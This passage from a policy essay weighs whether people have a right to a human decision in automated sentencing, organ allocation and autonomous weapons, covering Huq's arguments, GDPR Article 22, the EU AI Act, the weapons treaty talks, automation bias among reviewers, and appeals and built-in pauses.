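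The view that the aversion is an emotion responding to reasons has no row, because no rule follows from it alone. A government that accepts this view has to find out what people are reacting to and then apply the rule in the matching row.

None of these views supports the court in *Mercy*. Even Woods, who wants the more accurate decider, should want an appeal, since a machine with an appeal makes fewer fatal mistakes than the same machine without one. The views differ on an accurate machine judge whose verdicts a human court can overturn. Survival and autonomy give no reason to reject such a judge, and neither does finality, unless Yost is right that no court should execute anyone. Some defenders of respect would still object, because they want a human to make the first decision as well.

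Driving causes the least disagreement, because driving seldom involves judging a person. But a pedestrian who refuses to ride in driverless cars can't keep them off her street. Any say she has over them must come through the city's licensing rules, as it does with human drivers.

The disagreement is greatest over weapons. If a machine halved civilian deaths, Woods would consider using it close to obligatory, while Skerker and colleagues would say that it wronged every soldier it killed. A right to appeal can't narrow this disagreement, because the target of an attack has no chance to appeal.

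### Huq's case against a general right

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq asks whether anything justifies a general right to have a human decide. He points out that humans are involved in every machine decision, since engineers choose a program's goal and training data, and staff maintain it afterwards. The right must therefore be to human judgment after the program has classified a particular person. But this right is only "something like an aesthetic preference" unless someone can explain why the timing matters.

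Huq considers four possible justifications:

1. Humans might be more accurate across the whole population.
2. The decision subject has an interest in taking part and in the giving of reasons.
3. The state might owe people a reasoned decision about their individual case.
4. Machine decisions might have harmful effects that spread to other people or build up over time.

He concludes that none of them supports a general right. On accuracy, he notes that American courts don't promise each defendant a correct verdict, only a system that keeps the overall risk of error acceptably low. For tasks that humans and machines can both do, he thinks machines usually wrongly flag fewer people and wrongly clear fewer. He cites a study of domestic violence cases in which using a program to guide releases could have cut the share of released defendants who reoffended from 20% to 10%. He notes that critics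 doubt anyone can predict whether a particular person will be violent.

Huq takes seriously the concern that a machine's errors may fall mostly on a disadvantaged group. But he thinks going back to human decision-makers would produce the same uneven pattern with more errors in total. That is often plausible but not guaranteed, since human errors may be spread more evenly than a machine's.

The second and third justifications resemble the arguments from autonomy and respect. Huq refuses to rely on the word "dignity" without a fuller theory to explain it, and cites a survey that found Supreme Court justices used it in five senses. This is a good objection to campaign slogans, but it is less effective against Skerker and colleagues or Susienka, who explain in some detail what a human decider has that a machine lacks.

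His conclusion is also limited to decisions that states make in large numbers, with enough past data to support predictions, such as those about welfare, bail and sentencing. He leaves out many matters that courts now settle by trial, and thinks the American right to a jury would probably stop a machine from deciding guilt. Someone could agree that there is no general right to a human decision and still defend a specific right to one for lethal decisions.

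### What a well-calibrated machine would offer

Huq would give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision" rather than a human one. He thinks this right is usually the best answer to worries about unfair procedure, privacy and discrimination. Calibration has a narrower meaning in statistics, where a program is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the defendants it rates as 90% likely to be guilty are in fact guilty.

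Calibration in this narrow sense protects innocent people less than they might hope. Suppose a program gives every defendant a score of either 90% or 10%, and is perfectly calibrated for two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 500 | 260 |
| Innocent | 500 | 740 |
| People with a score of 90% | 500 | 200 |
| Innocent people among them | 50 | 20 |
| Chance that an innocent person scores 90% | 10% | 2.7% |

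An innocent person in group A is almost four times as likely to get the damning score as one in group B. Huq explains that the common measures of false positives can't all be equal across groups at once, and he treats the problem as one of fairness rather than accuracy. A court would still have to decide which measure a defendant may insist on.

Calibration also doesn't determine how much certainty a court should require. Even a perfectly calibrated judge would make the errors that a threshold like the one in *Mercy* accepts. A court can later correct such errors in a welfare decision, but a defendant who faces the death penalty needs an appeal as well as a calibrated score.

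### Three versions of the right

Many governments endorse a right to a human decision, mostly in ethical guidelines. *The right to human decision*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among the supporters of this right. The paper distinguishes three forms of it: a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out and have a human decide instead, and a rule that bars machines from making certain decisions.

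A right to contest suits a liver patient, who can challenge her data months before an organ arrives, but it is useless to someone a drone has already targeted. An opt-out suits a patient choosing a treatment but works badly for a shared waiting list, because a hospital can't offer the same liver to patients in two different orders. Only excluding machines from the decision could protect the target of a weapon. Exclusion also does the most harm if the machine is better, because even people who would prefer the machine can't have it.

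The paper also warns that it isn't always clear whether a human or an AI made a decision, and that hybrid deciders will make this harder to tell. A doctor who ranks patients after reading a program's summaries formally makes the decision, but what the summaries left out may have determined the order.

The legal scholar Jeremias Adam-Prassl, in *The Right to a Human Decision*, goes further than Huq and argues that the right has achieved none of what people wanted from it, from accurate decisions to the protection of dignity. He would replace a general right to have humans take part in each decision ("humans in the loop") with human involvement before, after and above the loop. In a transplant service, for example, patients could help choose which factors the ranking uses and later contest their own scores, and a regulator could suspend the program.

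That would give patients more say than a doctor who signs every ranking without reading it. It would do less for a defendant who thinks somebody should have considered whether he, in particular, should die. A public consultation about the sentencing formula, held years before his arrest, doesn't consider his case. If human review has failed because reviewers are careless or overworked, careful review might still succeed.

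### What European and British law requires

The best-known version of the right is in Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban with exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented or the decision is necessary for a contract. In those two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Huq notes that the GDPR does not apply to criminal investigations, where a separate EU directive sets similar limits.

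In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments that would have loosened Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, explains that the change could have made it easier to justify automated decisions in contracts. It also reports that the first compromise draft in the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the change. On 21 October the Council announced the member states' agreed position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Lexie White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that final negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament had agreed on its own position. As of December 2026, Article 22 therefore remains in its original form.

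The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves. Companies must design "high-risk" systems so that the people overseeing them can override their results, stop them and stay aware of the danger of relying on them too much. High-risk uses include helping judges apply the law and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. People seriously affected by a decision can often ask what part a high-risk system played in it. The Act exempts military systems and mostly leaves cars to separate vehicle rules.

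These duties will start later than lawmakers first planned. Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside other products. The Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) put the changes forward for adoption in June.

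Britain has moved further away from a ban. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows organisations to automate most significant decisions if they tell the person and let her comment, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. In the United States, Wisconsin's highest court ruled in 2016 that a risk score may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community (cited by Huq).

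These rules mostly protect people's ability to have a say, and give much less protection against decisions that can't be reversed. Article 22 applies the same test to a refused loan and a refused transplant, although the borrower can still contest the decision next month and the patient may be dead by then. A law designed to protect people from irreversible decisions would require review before those decisions took effect.

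### The talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Talks on them take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a few powerful countries can block a decision. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from countries including the United States and Russia kept a conference in November 2026 from opening negotiations on a binding treaty. The conference instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding.

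The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover weapons with automated targeting. Most participating governments disagreed, saying those laws were not written with such weapons in mind. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference called the result a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

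If autonomous weapons only had to be safe, voluntary norms could be enough for an army that tested its weapons well, but civilians can't check another country's tests, so Simpson and Müller want governments to license each type of weapon. Those who object on grounds of respect need a rule that distinguishes weapons aimed at people from those aimed at incoming shells. The Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control", and the drafters will have to define "meaningful". Someone who approves a target every 45 seconds, as can happen in Project Maven, formally controls each attack but has little time to exercise that control.

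### Why a human reviewer may change nothing

Adding a human reviewer provides recourse only if she can recognise a bad decision and change it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly, makes her less likely to do either. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

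Court reviewers who did as well as those experts would catch fewer than half of the machine's errors, and reviewers who did as badly as the novices would catch a fifth. If a machine wrongly condemned 10 people in every 1,000, between 5 and 6 of them would still die after review by the better group, and 8 after review by the worse one. Reading scans is very different from judging guilt, so these numbers only illustrate how much depends on the reviewer.

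The radiologists also got about 18% of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was correct. If their answers replaced those of a program that was right 99% of the time, accuracy would fall to about 82%. So a reviewer with the final say can miss most of an accurate program's errors and also introduce many new ones.

A court can avoid part of this problem by letting the reviewer stop an execution but not order one. She then can't add any wrongful deaths, and any guilty people she spares can stay in prison. A hospital ranking patients can't do this, because moving one patient up the list moves another down.

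A reviewer also needs information that the program lacked. A background check confused Catherine Taylor with another woman, and she lost a job opportunity and housing assistance. In the account Huq cites, one conscientious person discovered the mistake by looking into the result. Taylor would have gained nothing from a review that only checked that the program's output had been read correctly.

The GDPR leaves room for superficial reviews. Official guidance on Article 22 calls for meaningful human involvement, but Huq points out that the regulation doesn't define it. It could mean a fresh look at the merits or only a check that the process ran correctly. One practical way to test a reviewer would be to slip cases with known errors into her files. If she catches only 10 out of 50, her approval is much weaker evidence that a decision is correct than it appears. The test can overstate how many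 real errors she catches if the planted ones are easier to spot, but it is still better than assuming she will recognize every error she sees.

### Appeals, delays, choices and published error rates

An appeal before the irreversible act is the best of the alternatives where there is time for one. It addresses the concerns about survival, finality and autonomy, and an appeal heard by a person partly addresses the concern about respect. The appeal must also give the person the means to contest the decision. A defendant can't use the algorithmic recourse that helps a refused borrower, so he needs the evidence against him and someone to investigate it.

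A built-in delay, or "machine hesitation", can give people time to review a decision. A machine might pause and hand the case to a person before any irreversible act, or only when its confidence is low. The second version uses reviewers' time better. Suppose a program issues 1,000 death sentences, 10 of them wrong, and reviewers have 1,000 hours. If they spend an hour on each case, they might catch 2 errors. If the program instead picks out the 100 cases where its confidence is lowest, and these contain 8 of the errors, the reviewers can spend ten hours on each. If they catch 60% of those 8 errors, they save about 5 people.

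But a machine that pauses only when its confidence is low won't pause for mistakes it makes with high confidence. In *Mercy*, the judge had little reason to doubt David Webb's guilt once a detective had hidden his phone. A pause before every execution would at least have given Webb's brother a chance to find the records. The pause would also have to be long, because exonerations from death row in the United States took ten years on average. A thirty-day pause would mostly postpone the same deaths.

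How long a weapon can usefully pause for human review depends on the target. A drone circling above a man who may be carrying a rifle can often wait for a person to check, unlike a system that shoots down incoming shells.

Ploug and Holm propose letting patients refuse AI. Giving people this kind of choice seems to respect everyone's wishes, but in court, asking for a human judge could make a defendant look guilty. Suppose a machine convicts 1% of innocent defendants and 98% of guilty ones, while a human judge convicts 5% and 80%. Innocent defendants who want to go free should choose the machine, and guilty ones the human. Judges would soon suspect anyone who asked for a human, including an innocent man who only wanted a person to hear him. A court could reduce the suspicion by also sending some defendants to human judges at random.

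Published error rates would inform such choices better and show whether people's aversion falls when they have good evidence. But the publisher needs a way to find the errors. Even on American death row, exonerations fall well short of the estimated number of innocent prisoners. A court that executed everyone on the day of the trial would discover hardly any of its mistakes, so it could publish a very low error rate. That rate would be informative only if outsiders tested its program on cases with known answers and reported, for each group, how often the program condemned innocent people.

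### Whether public aversion is a reason in itself

Even if the public's aversion to automated decisions is irrational, policymakers have some reason to respect it. Fear is unpleasant even when it is unfounded, and a town might sensibly reroute a harmless power line that frightens its residents if doing so is cheap. Rerouting the line would be harder to defend if it meant closing a hospital.

A mistaken aversion can also have real effects on who survives. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 patients survive when doctors choose their treatment and 850 when a program does, but only 300 of every 1,000 survive if they stay at home. If a share *q* of patients would stay at home to avoid the program, the number of survivors per 1,000 would be

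850(1 − *q*) + 300*q* = 850 − 550*q*.

This falls below 800 when *q* is more than about 9%. A hospital that expected a larger share of patients to stay away would save more lives by keeping the doctors, even if it was certain that those patients were wrong. If it could afford both, it would save even more by offering doctors only to patients who refused the program.

In this case the hospital is responding to what people will do, which is a stronger reason than their opinion alone. Some patients would prefer a doctor of their own race, but few people think a hospital should plan its staffing around that preference. Aversion to machines may be more respectable than racial prejudice, but showing this requires one of the arguments about finality, autonomy or respect. A policymaker who accepts one of those arguments doesn't need to cite how many people share the aversion.

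Counting opinions also requires deciding whose to count. Most voters will never stand trial for murder. If they insist on human judges who make more mistakes than a machine would, more innocent defendants will be convicted, including some who would have chosen the machine. Huq describes a similar case in Flint, Michigan, where in 2018 the city gave in to community pressure and dropped a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes. The people who replaced it found far fewer, which left residents who had never objected to the program with defective pipes.

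In a democracy, voters are entitled to decide how their state exercises power, and experts disagree about how much of that power machines should ever have. In November 2026 Axios reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, while Meta's head of AI and the head of OpenAI supported keeping humans in charge. Anthropic's chief executive called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will.

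Surveys are a poor guide to what voters would decide, because people who say that machines should never make life-and-death decisions seem to apply that principle loosely. A brief glance from a human judge can be enough to make an algorithm's decision seem fair, so a government that only wanted to calm the public could hire reviewers to look over the results quickly. Protecting defendants and patients would require paying for reviewers with enough time to disagree with the algorithm, and telling voters how often they disagreed.
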